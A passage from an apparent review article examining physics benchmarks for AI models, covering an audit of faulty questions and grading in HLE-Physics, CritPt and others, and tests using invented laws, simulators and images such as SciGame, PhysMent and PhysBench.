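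The re-grading counts a bad response to a faulty question as a benchmark error, so the 143 benchmark errors provide little information about how well GPT-5.6-Sol understands physics. Only 107 of the rejected answers were responses to sound questions, and the model was wrong in 12 of those, or 11%. On HLE-Physics, it was wrong in 8 of 12.

For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the team didn't have the original graders' verdicts on individual questions, so it couldn't count grader errors. The specialists found 30 faulty questions and two model errors among the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, and 21 faulty questions and five model errors among the 56 in CritPt. Ansari and colleagues add these to the table's figures and attribute 63% of 308 cases to the benchmarks. That total mixes two kinds of count, because the 51 faulty questions include many that the original grader had marked GPT-5.6-Sol as answering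 correctly.

### Four questions and their faults

One CritPt challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins sit at the corners of a honeycomb. Each spin interacts with each of its three neighbours through a different spin component (x, y or z). With all three interaction strengths set to 1 on a small lattice, the task is to find the number of lowest-energy states, the number of those that belong to a class called flux-free, and their energy to three decimal places.

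The statement doesn't write out the formula for the energy. Physicists use two conventions, Pauli matrices σ, which take the values ±1, and spin operators S = σ/2, which take the values ±1/2. A product of two spin operators is a quarter of the corresponding product of Pauli matrices, so an interaction strength of 1 gives energies that differ by a factor of four. The choice doesn't affect the number of states, but CritPt requires every part of an answer to match, so a model that chose the other convention would fail the whole challenge. The reviewer repaired it by stating the formula with Pauli matrices:

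H = −Σ σᵢˣσⱼˣ − Σ σᵢʸσⱼʸ − Σ σᵢᶻσⱼᶻ,

where each sum runs over the links of one direction. Calling the original a benchmark error takes some judgement. Kitaev's own 2006 paper uses Pauli matrices, and a specialist might have taken that convention for granted.

One UGPhysics question asks whether a particle with a restoring force −kx and a resistance proportional to its speed, with coefficient r, can for some initial conditions return to equilibrium faster when r < r₀ than when r = r₀. The question never defines r₀, which is presumably the critical damping value, 2√(mk). The reference answer is no, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes.

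If the particle starts at rest at a distance x₀ from equilibrium and ω = √(k/m), its position under critical damping is x₀(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. With half that damping, the particle reaches equilibrium at ωt ≈ 2.42, when the critically damped particle is still about 0.30x₀ away. The model's answer is therefore right. The reference answer comes from the textbook rule that critical damping gives the fastest decay without overshooting, which applies to a different question.

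In an HLE-Physics question, one observer sees four stars with equal angles between every pair. A second observer, in another frame of reference, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer. For two light rays with energies E₁ and E₂, all observers agree on the product E₁E₂(1 − cos θ₁₂). The energies cancel in the ratio

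(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / ((1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)),

so it has the same value for both observers. That value is 1, because the first observer sees equal angles. The quantity asked for is therefore (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, which was GPT-5.6-Sol's answer. The reference answer is −√2. A quick check would have exposed the slip, since 1 − cos θ is never negative.

The specialists' repairs could also change the correct answer. A CMT-Benchmark question lists four statements about a quantum Ising model, a row or grid of spins in a magnetic field, and asks which are true. The original reference answer was (a) and (c), while GPT-5.6-Sol chose (a) and (b). The reviewer found that (a) holds only for a one-dimensional chain with each pair of neighbours counted once. The reviewer therefore specified such a chain, limited (b) to the case where one of the two fields is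 zero, and replaced the quantity in (c) with a related one. After the repair, the correct answer was (a), (b) and (c), and the model gave it. Another expert could have repaired (b) or (c) in a way that made it false.

### Scores before and after

The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's scores on the original questions and on those left after the review. The last column is the average number of questions solved per attempt, which is the mean score times the number of questions.

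| Benchmark | Questions | Mean@4 (%) | Pass@4 (%) | Solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 55.9 → 91.4 | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 72.0 → 98.0 | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 (mean@5) → 87.5 | – → 94.4 | 22.6 → 47.3 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 34.0 → 95.4 | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 24.0 → 96.0 | 13.0 → 70.0 |
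| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 85.0 → 93.9 | 83.0 → 75.5 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the gain came mostly from better grading. The team replaced the rule-based graders with an LLM judge adapted from the one for Humanity's Last Exam, and the model's count of solved problems rose from 26.5 to 78.5 on PHYBench and from 13 to 70 on PRISM-Physics. Each count is out of the original 100 questions, with those the team dropped counted as failures. The new judge doesn't seem too lenient, since it rejected about 5% of the model's answers to the remaining PRISM-Physics questions, where the reviewers found no model errors.

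The PRISM-Physics score before re-grading is uncertain. The original grader accepted 13 answers per attempt in the main evaluation but 26 in the single attempt that the team used to collect answers for review. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The grader rejected (bV₀/m)t when the reference had bV₀t/m, so it is probably sensitive to small changes in how the model writes its answers.

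On HLE-Physics, the number of solved questions fell slightly, from about 95 of 202 to about 91 of 116. The model's score rose by 31 points because the team removed 86 questions, nearly all of which it had failed. The 91 solved questions would be 45% of the original set. UGPhysics shows the same effect on a smaller scale, with the number of solved questions falling from 83 to 75.5. The corrected scores on these two benchmarks therefore depend on whether the team was right to remove the questions.

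CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison of results before and after the review. The team didn't have the benchmark's own grading code, so it used the same LLM judge both times, and it dropped only one question. The rise from 30.5 to 42.8 solved questions therefore comes from the corrected problem statements and reference answers, apart from some random variation.

GPT-5.6-Sol's original and corrected CritPt scores were measured under different conditions. The original 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran the model without an agent harness. For the corrected set, the team gave the model tools and maximum reasoning effort, and used reference answers that its own reviewers had derived. Tools alone nearly doubled GPT-5's score when CritPt came out, but some of GPT-5.6-Sol's gain must still be due to the corrections or the grading. Even if it had failed all 16 challenges missing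 from the corrected set, its 47.3 solved challenges would be 68% of the original 70, about twice its original score.

The abstract gives mean@4 for HLE-Physics and CMT-Benchmark but pass@4 for CritPt. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) compared the 94.4% for CritPt with the original 32%. The article warns that the two sets of questions differ, but the scores also measure different things, and the figure comparable to the original 32.3% is 87.5%.

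### The effect of reviewing only failures

Where physicists reviewed only rejected answers, a faulty question stayed in the set if GPT-5.6-Sol had matched its reference answer. Such matches were common on CMT-Benchmark, where physicists reviewed everything. The benchmark had 30 faulty questions, but the model failed all four original attempts on only 14 of its 50 questions. It therefore matched the reference at least once on 16 or more of the faulty questions, perhaps by guessing an unstated assumption.

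The team removed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, which favoured that model over the others. The table compares mean@4 for four models on the expert-written benchmarks (the original CritPt scores are again mean@5).

| Model | HLE-Physics (%) | CMT-Benchmark (%) | CritPt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3 → 78.7 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 32.3 → 87.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0 → 72.8 | 61.5 → 84.2 | 23.4 → 66.7 |
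| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.8 → 51.1 | 45.0 → 60.7 | 15.4 → 40.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.3 → 38.8 | 27.5 → 54.6 | 5.4 → 28.2 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was level with GPT-5.6-Sol on the original HLE-Physics but almost six points behind on the corrected version. Its average fell from about 95 solved questions per attempt to 84.5, while GPT-5.6-Sol's fell by about four. Kimi K3 lost any credit it had earned on the 86 removed questions. GPT-5.6-Sol kept its credit for matching the reference answers to faulty questions that nobody reviewed.

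On CMT-Benchmark, at least 16 of the 36 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol solved in one or more attempts were faulty. If the same share of its 104 accepted questions on HLE-Physics were faulty, removing them as well would leave it with about 45 of 70, or 65%. This rough estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the model matched the faulty references in every attempt.

The corrected UGPhysics score suggests that the original grader also accepted some wrong answers. It had accepted answers to 78 of the 82 remaining questions, but the model passed only 77 under the new judge, even with four attempts at each. Either at least one accepted answer was wrong or the new judge rejected correct answers. The original grader's power-of-ten rule could have let a wrong answer through.

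Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after the review cover different questions. They reply that the removed questions aren't simply ones the model fails, because it had often solved them correctly and the reference answer was wrong. This happened with the four stars, where the removal denied the model credit it deserved. But their reply doesn't account for the faulty questions that stayed in. They also accept that the repairs to CMT-Benchmark and CritPt rest on expert judgement, and that nobody has measured a corrected score on the full CritPt set.

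### Disagreement among the reviewers

Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 answers and chose the same label for 140 (71%). A third review settled the other 56. The remaining 54 answers had only one reviewer.

The broad conclusion that the model was usually not at fault doesn't depend on how the team resolved the disagreements. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the question and the other the grader, so the model was not at fault either way. In 19 cases the students disagreed over whether to blame the question or the model, and in three over whether to blame the grader or the model. Even if all 22 of these had been resolved as model errors, and none was already among the 12 model errors, the model would have been at fault in 34 of 250 cases, or 14%.

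The HLE-Physics score depends more on how disputes were settled. Thirteen of the disputes on that benchmark were over whether the question was faulty or the model's answer was wrong. If all 13 questions had been kept and the model's answers marked wrong, it would have scored about 91 of 129, or 71%, instead of the published 78.7%.

Agreement between two students is also weaker evidence than usual because both had read the same AI-written preliminary review. If the reviewing model shared GPT-5.6-Sol's misconceptions, its review would tend to support GPT-5.6-Sol's answer and fault the reference. Human reviewers were responsible for the final labels, but how much the preliminary reviews influenced them is unknown. The team could have measured this influence by having a second group of students work without the AI reviews. Readers can check several of the published examples themselves, however,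 and a few lines of algebra confirm the errors in the star and damping questions.

### The questions GPT-5.6-Sol still missed

The six corrected sets contain 462 questions. On 45 of these, GPT-5.6-Sol gave an accepted answer in fewer than two of its four attempts. Of those 45 questions, 19 are in HLE-Physics, six each in PHYBench, UGPhysics and CritPt, five in CMT-Benchmark and three in PRISM-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe three patterns among the failures.

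The first type of error is answering a slightly different question. One HLE-Physics problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams in quantum field theory. All four attempts found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192. The model then reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or 35/384. Physicists divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so calculations usually need the reciprocals, which seems to be why the model added those instead. In a PHYBench problem about interference of sodium light, all four attempts used a wavelength despite an instruction in the question not to use it.

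Another pattern is overlooking a case that the question allows. One CMT-Benchmark question includes a claim that a system is superconducting. The range of parameters includes zero hopping, where electrons can't move between sites. They can still form pairs, but pairs that can't move carry no current, so the claim fails. The model accepted the claim in all four attempts. On a CritPt challenge, the model left out the complex phases of parameters that describe how particles respond to light, and in one attempt it stated that the parameters were real. These phases can change the sign of the predicted coupling and the points where it vanishes.

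The model also used correct results where they don't apply. In a problem about an exploding projectile, it treated the fragments' landing positions as if they described the centre of mass. The centre of mass stays on the original path while all the fragments are in flight, but if they land at different times, their landing positions don't describe the system at a single moment. In another problem, three of the four attempts took a minus sign from a published paper that calculates a related quantity. The paper is right, but the sign doesn't belong in the requested answer.

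In most of these examples, the model had the physics right but read the problem carelessly or left a condition unchecked. A student would lose marks for such mistakes too, and in research an unchecked condition can invalidate a whole result. The examples suggest that the corrected sets are still difficult partly because their problems contain small traps.

The leading models' corrected scores are near 90%, which leaves little room to distinguish them. With 49 to 116 questions per benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected scores have standard errors of about three to five points, so a lead of a few points could be due to chance. The corrected CritPt still separates weaker models well, with Kimi K3 scoring 66.7% and Qwen3.8-27B scoring 28.2%.

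### Separate checks and responses

Anthropic had corrected CritPt for its own use before the audit came out. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, experts rewrote 31 problem statements that were ambiguous or underspecified or contained typos. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the resulting version, which Anthropic calls CritPt-Corrected, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on the Yale group's version.

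The two corrections used different models, questions and judges, so the close agreement of the scores is partly luck. But two groups of experts found defects in a similar share of the problems, 31 of 71 and 21 of 56. Anthropic used its own model Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The system card doesn't explain where the company got the reference solutions.

GPT-6 Astra's 98% on TheoPhysEval, Raju's set of unpublished problems, supports the audit's main finding. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results from September, and that GPT-6 Astra at first solved nearly 90% of the full set. Corrected reference answers may explain much of the later rise to 98%. According to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, several contributors found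 small mistakes in their calculations after GPT-6 Astra disputed their answers. The one problem it failed was a kind of brain-teaser. Raju doesn't plan a second edition, because the people who write the problems now limit how hard a reliable test can be.

The six benchmark teams do not appear to have published a rebuttal of the audit. Artificial Analysis now runs the revised CritPt and HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

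Ansari and colleagues also warn that rewarding a model for matching faulty reference answers teaches it the errors and penalises correct reasoning. They expect some errors in any large benchmark and advise developers to use training methods that can tolerate them.

### Open problems

The team also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of software that had worked on unsolved conjectures in mathematics. The agents made much less progress than in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems. The paper doesn't list the problems or count the attempts, so this is an informal observation.

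Sous, who helped lead the audit, says that over a week of work on a hard problem, models drift, contradict their earlier choices, forget what they have established, and often can't identify a worthwhile next step. As an example of what a calculation leaves out, Sous cites Robert Laughlin's 1983 explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect. No computer could solve the equations for so many interacting electrons, so Laughlin correctly guessed a formula for their joint quantum state from its symmetry and its behaviour in limiting cases. A benchmark question about the effect would normally supply the formula and ask what follows from it.

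The News International reports that Sous expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. Sous calls the earlier step of building a model of something confusing "very artistic" and isn't sure that AI can carry out research from start to finish.

Since the audit, AI has solved some open problems in mathematical physics. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI settled part of the Yang–Mills existence problem, which asks for a rigorous basis for the theory behind the nuclear forces, and that Anthropic's Claude solved an open question about black holes. Lean, a proof-checking program, or independent recalculation confirmed the results, although critics called the Yang–Mills announcement exaggerated. Answers to both problems can be checked without an experiment, but in quantum gravity a model can produce a consistent theory that no existing machine could test. No AI system has yet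 led a major discovery in physics.

Several groups are now building tests closer to research. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, each with its context, assumptions and earlier progress. Because there are no reference answers, it uses problems whose proposed solutions are comparatively easy to check. In FrontierPhysics, another benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, agents review the literature, carry out simulations or analyses, and submit their results with a manuscript.

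## Tests with invented laws and simulated experiments

Leading models now score near 90% on well-posed text problems, as Ansari and colleagues found. But a right answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned from the stated facts or recalled the method or result from a similar problem in its training. Physicists use recall too, but it helps less in research, where nobody has solved the problem before. To separate reasoning from recall, researchers change something that recall depends on, such as the numbers in a problem, the laws of physics, or the information the model starts with.

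### New numbers in old problems

The mildest way to alter a problem is to change its numbers. *ABench-Physics*, which researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group released in July 2025, has 400 fixed problems at graduate or olympiad level and 100 easier ones whose numbers a program can change, recalculating the answer each time. The team released three variants of each easier problem, and a model earns credit for the problem only if it solves every variant. Answers must be within 1% of the reference.

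Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the fixed problems, with 43.0%. For the other 100 problems, the 15 models and settings averaged 69.5% on the original versions and 47.0% on the variants. The team took the 22.5-point drop as a sign that models rely on memorisation.

Requiring correct answers to all three variants could explain the whole drop, since a model with an independent 75% chance on each version would solve all three only 42% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% on the originals and 53% on the variants, and every other model also lost less than the same calculation predicts. A fair control would pose each original problem three times and require three right answers, but the team reports no such control.

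New numbers also leave the method unchanged, so the variants can expose memorised answers but not memorised methods. The team chose the 400 fixed problems partly because models scored poorly on them. As in Humanity's Last Exam, this filter also lets through problems whose reference answers are wrong. The scores are out of date, because every model tested dates from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Three worlds with other laws

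Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, changed the laws themselves. Zhang, the sole author, wrote short everyday descriptions of three worlds:

- In the first, force is proportional to velocity, so F = mv replaces F = ma. A block moves at full pace the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go.
- The second follows Aristotle's mechanics. Heavy things fall faster than light ones, a cart stops when nobody pushes it, and smoke rises of its own accord.
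- In the third, Decay World, every measured quantity of an isolated system loses 1% of its value each second.

The model never sees the laws, only 10 to 12 observations. It then goes through four stages, each in a new session that passes on only the text of its earlier answers:

1. **Induction.** The model writes the smallest set of rules that explains the observations. It must avoid a list of physics terms, such as "energy" and "momentum", even to deny that they apply.
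2. **Formulation.** It rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
3. **Prediction.** It applies the rules to five new situations.
4. **Review.** It looks for mistakes in its own earlier answers.

Zhang fixed the pass criteria before running the models. A Claude model and a GPT model judged every answer, and a person settled their disagreements. A trial passes only if it passes the first three stages, including all five predictions. In the first two worlds, the rules must also be well organised, with no duplicates and, in longer lists, at least one rule that refers to another. Zhang scored the review separately.

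Each model had five trials in each world. The counts in the last column come from Zhang's results for individual trials and do not depend on how the model worded or organised its rules.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All three models | Every prediction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
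| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

In the F = mv world, the models often applied the law correctly in trials they failed. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three only because its rules were badly organised. Zhang reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell back on F = ma in the four trials where it failed the first stage. But in three of those four it then made every prediction correctly, which it could hardly have done with F = ma. A model fails the first stage if it uses a forbidden word, so wording may explain some of these failures.

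One question in the Aristotelian world rewards recall. It asks what happens to a feather released in a chamber without air, and the expected answer is that no such chamber can exist. None of the 12 observations implies this, so a model has to recognise Aristotle's physics and remember that he rejected the vacuum. Zhang marked Claude Opus 4.7 wrong in one trial for predicting that the feather would fall straight down.

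### A flywheel in Decay World

Decay World gives the clearest evidence of models returning to familiar physics. In its three numerical observations, a spring's swing shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, sealed water cools from 353 K to 319 K in 10 seconds, and a spinning top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds. Each quantity loses 1% of its value every second.

One prediction concerns a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second. After 100 seconds its rate should be

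200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 73 radians per second.

According to Zhang, the most common mistake is to assume that energy is what decays and to calculate the measured quantity from it. A flywheel's energy is proportional to the square of its rotation rate, so if energy falls by 1% a second, the rate falls by only about 0.5%. The flywheel would then still turn at 200 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 121 radians per second, so the predicted slowdown is too small. The observations rule out this assumption, because under it the top would have slowed only to about 78 radians per second instead of 60.5. The same assumption does no harm for a cup of tea, because thermal energy is roughly proportional to temperature.

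The 15 trials produced 60 numerical predictions, of which 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. Getting every direction right means little, because all the observations and all four numerical questions describe things running down. The strict pass rule also exaggerates the failure, since four independent predictions that are each right 62% of the time would all be right in only about 14% of trials.

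One of the four questions has a second defensible answer. A marble orbits a heavy sphere at a radius of 1 metre, and the expected answer for its radius after 60 seconds is 0.55 metres. The observations give no numbers for orbits, but they describe a rolling ball that steadily loses speed. If the same loss took 1% of the marble's angular momentum each second, the radius, which is proportional to the square of the angular momentum, would shrink by 2% a second and reach 0.30 metres. Zhang's rule can't hold for both the radius and the speed of the marble unless the sphere's pull also changes.

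The models often missed their own errors. In 22 of the 30 trials with a failure in the first three stages, the model reported no earlier error. The judges were unreliable too. When they disagreed about the Aristotelian world, the human reviewer sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 cases, but in the F = mv world the reviewer sided with the Claude judge in 10 of 12. In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes reported forbidden words that the response didn't contain.

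With only five trials per model, the difference between 4 of 5 and 2 of 5 could easily be chance. The first two stages test instruction-following as well as physics, since a model can fail them for vocabulary or layout. The wrong numbers in Decay World are better evidence about reasoning, because wording can't explain most of them.

### PhysMent: taking measurements in a simulator

Zhang's models couldn't test a rule before relying on it. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary laws of mechanics but withholds some of the data. Each of its 105 scenes runs in the MuJoCo simulator, and the model has 26 tools for pushing and moving objects, advancing time and reading quantities such as velocity. A typical task is to find which of two spheres is hollow by letting them roll. The model has 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns and can submit only one answer.

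A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference. A second, combined score gives 40% of its weight to correctness, 15% each to unused turns and to reasoning whose numbers come from the simulator, and 10% each to valid tool calls, varied wording and accuracy on held-out categories. Rewarding unused turns works against the purpose of the test, because the team lists answering too early among the models' main failures. Claude Opus 4.7 came sixth of seven in accuracy but second in the combined score, partly because it answered early.

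The team sorted scenes by the number of physical concepts they require and by the length of the experiment. Easy scenes take at most three steps. In hard scenes, a later step depends on an earlier result. For example, the model may have to tilt a ramp repeatedly to find the angle at which a block starts to slide. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The three category columns are averages over the four turn limits and exclude scenes with hidden or added objects.

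| Model | Easy, one concept | Hard, one concept | Hard, several concepts | All scenes, 5 turns | All scenes, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6 | 36.7 | 66.7 | 51.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.2 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 29.5 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 31.7 | 42.3 | 53.3 |
| GLM-5 | 61.1 | 1.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 33.3 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 27.6 |
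| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 71.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were frontier models in the spring of 2026. The other four are open-weight models, including the much older DeepSeek-R1. The test includes neither GPT-5.6-Sol nor GPT-6 Astra.

Chan and colleagues report that scores drop from about 80% on qualitative tasks to below 30% on quantitative ones. But the higher figure, 80.6%, is GPT-5.5's score on easy scenes with one concept, and some of these ask for a number, such as the speed of a falling body. The team attributes the low scores on hard single-concept scenes to the long experiments they need. However, hard scenes with several concepts need equally long experiments, and every model did much better on those. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 25% of the easy scenes and 71.7% of the hard ones with several concepts, which is difficult to explain by skill in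 physics.

Faulty scenes may be part of the explanation. The team printed one example for each of six kinds of failure, and in four of them the scene or its reference answer is at fault:

- One scene asks which of two ropes has the higher tension. GLM-5 named the right rope, but the reference answer is the number of the mass hanging from it.
- Another asks which of two blocks slides further after the same push. The scene file had the wrong friction settings, so the block with supposedly low friction moved 0.1 metres and the other 4 metres. Kimi K2.5 reported what it had measured and lost the point.
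- A third gives a disk's mass as 2 kg, but the simulator reports 3.14 kg. GPT-5.5 used the simulator's value and calculated an energy of 19.6 joules, while the reference is 12.5.
- In a fourth, two masses ride on one rotating platform. The reference answer is the number of the mass that spins faster, although both would turn at the same rate.

In the second and third examples, the model lost the point because it relied on the simulator, which is what the benchmark is meant to encourage. Each scene file contains an answer that someone typed in, although the team says the physics engine verifies the answers.

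The team also found that its automatic grader had rejected 150 correct responses, about 5% of the 2,940 runs, over details such as rounding or the name of an object. The published accuracies apparently haven't been corrected for this. At least 99.9% of each model's tool calls were valid, so tool syntax caused almost no trouble. PhysMent therefore tests physics along with planning under a turn limit and guessing the expected answer format, and its faults make the low scores hard to interpret.

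### Finding an unknown law by experiment

Two other benchmarks combine invented laws with experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces, such as gravity that fades quickly with distance or a force that periodically reverses. The model chooses the starting positions and speeds of test particles, and the simulator returns their paths with random noise added. The model then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new paths. It passes if its predictions are accurate and an LLM judge scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

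Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50.0% in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% in at least one of five, while the previous GPT model, GPT-5.4, had passed only 0.9% on a single attempt. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions than Claude Opus 4.7 but tended to settle on a law early and adjust its constants, even when the explanation was wrong. Both models failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension.

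Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured recall directly in *SciGame*. They took 20 textbook laws and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, most of them in physics, and made an altered version of each. The model had to predict readings with no observations, with four preset ones, or after running its own experiments. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's success rates in per cent when it received no candidate formulas. In the first three columns, a run succeeds if every prediction on new inputs is within a set tolerance.

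| Law | No observations | Four preset observations | Own experiments | Exact formula, own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, original | 56.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| Textbook, altered | 0.0 | 20.0 | 95.0 | 1.7 |
| 2026 paper, original | 23.6 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 19.4 |
| 2026 paper, altered | 0.0 | 41.7 | 98.6 | 16.7 |

Without observations, GPT-6 Astra predicted more than half of the textbook laws and none of the altered ones, which shows how much recall contributes to the first row. When it ran its own experiments, it predicted almost all the altered laws correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on altered textbook laws and 68.1% on altered recent ones. Running their own experiments helped only the stronger models. On the altered recent laws, GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker version of GPT-5.6, scored 30.6% with preset observations and 5.6% with its own.

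Zhao and colleagues regard finding the exact formula as the main remaining obstacle. GPT-6 Astra often fitted the data with a polynomial, which can predict well within the tested range even if it is not the true law. But requiring the exact formula is a strict standard, because the simulator can round its readings, and several formulas may then fit equally well. On recent papers, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula about as rarely for the original laws as for the altered ones, so the altered laws' unfamiliarity was not the main difficulty there.

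SciGame comes closest to separating reasoning from recall, since every model fails on the altered laws when it has no data. It partly measures instruction-following, because a model must state its confidence in each hypothesis and fails if it submits before that confidence reaches a threshold. Its simulators add no measurement noise. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) introduces SciLaws-Bench, which uses real measurements as well as altered laws. It has 118 problems from six disciplines and about 8 million data points.

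## PhysBench: physical properties and events in images and video

PhysBench tests whether a model can judge physical facts from pictures and short clips, such as which object is heaviest, how a light has changed or what follows a collision. The questions don't require equations. A camera doesn't record mass or friction, so a viewer has to infer them from how things look and behave. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of video models, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat a video as a partial and lossy record of the world.

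Chow and colleagues, from the University of Southern California, UC Berkeley and Toyota Research Institute, released PhysBench in January 2025. Their motivation was robotics, since a vision-language model that controls a robot arm should make it grip an egg more gently than an iron ball.

### From clips to questions

The 10,002 questions cover four domains with 19 subclasses:

- **Object properties:** number, mass, colour, and attributes such as stiffness or sharpness.
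- **Object relationships:** size, location, depth, distance and motion.
- **Scene:** temperature, air, light and the camera's viewpoint.
- **Dynamics:** collisions, throwing, fluids, chemistry, the handling of objects, and other events.

PhysBench uses images and clips from the web, simulations and the team's own phone recordings. The web material includes YouTube videos of school experiments, about 6,000 photographs from Unsplash, and existing sets of robot, first-person and driving videos. The team rendered simulated scenes from about 680 digital objects, changing one thing at a time, such as the colour of the light or the position of the camera. A program makes each change, so the right answer is already known. The phone recordings mostly show collisions and changes of light or viewpoint.

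Eighteen graduate students in science and engineering prepared the questions in five steps:

1. They collected clips, trimmed them and noted the physical principle at work.
2. GPT-4o wrote a caption for each clip, and people checked it.
3. People and GPT-4o drafted questions from the captions. Given the video itself, GPT-4o tended to explain the clip instead of writing a question.
4. People sorted the questions into domains and subclasses.
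5. Reviewers checked that each question had a clear answer and needed the images, not just common sense.

The work took 4,000 hours, or about 24 minutes per test question, although some of that time may have gone into the 89,998 further entries the team prepared for research. The team keeps the test answers private and scores submissions online, so outsiders can't check the answers, as with CritPt. The published statistics list 1,766 questions with one image, 2,749 with one video and 1,902 that mix several images or videos with text, which leaves more than 3,500 questions unaccounted for.

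### One question from each domain

The appendix contains 60 questions with responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-3V, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. The correct options given below are inferred from which responses were counted as successes.

A property question asks which fruit in a picture is probably the heaviest, a watermelon, a pear, a plum or a peach. All three models chose the watermelon. Phi-3V reached this answer by quoting typical weights for the four fruits, without using the picture, so the question breaks PhysBench's rule against questions that can be answered with common sense.

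In one relationships question, a person puts a ping-pong ball on the open mouth of a bottle and tilts the bottle, and the ball stays in place. Models are asked how the ball's size compares with the mouth's. The ball must be wider, because it doesn't fall in. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-3V answered that it was smaller, reasoning that it would otherwise not fit on the bottle. GPT-4o answered that the sizes were similar, which was also marked wrong, though the ball may be only slightly wider than the mouth.

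A scene question shows several objects, including a cereal box, a ski boot and a cymbal, and asks which camera movement would produce the effect in the clip. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so moving the camera closer makes everything look larger, and near objects grow faster than far ones. Moving the camera sideways mainly shifts near objects in the picture relative to far ones. The camera had moved closer, and only Phi-3V gave this answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash described the objects as looking smaller, and GPT-4o answered that the camera had moved sideways.

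The dynamics question shows a beam of light that appears to bend with the water from a container, and asks whether this demonstrates diffraction, interference, refraction or reflection. The answer is reflection. Light in water can't escape into air if it meets the surface at more than about 49° from the perpendicular, since sin 49° is roughly 1/1.33, where 1.33 is the refractive index of water. It reflects back instead, and repeated reflections carry it along the curve. All three models chose refraction, the change of direction when light passes from one material into another, but this beam stays inside the water.

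Some of the questions printed in the paper are vague. One asks where a bridge is "primarily located" relative to a car driving on it. GPT-4o noted that the bridge extends both in front of and behind the car, then chose "farther from the camera than the car", but the answer counted as correct was "closer".

### Guessing and unequal question sets

If a model knows the answer to a fraction p of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score s is p + (1 − p)/4, so

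p = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

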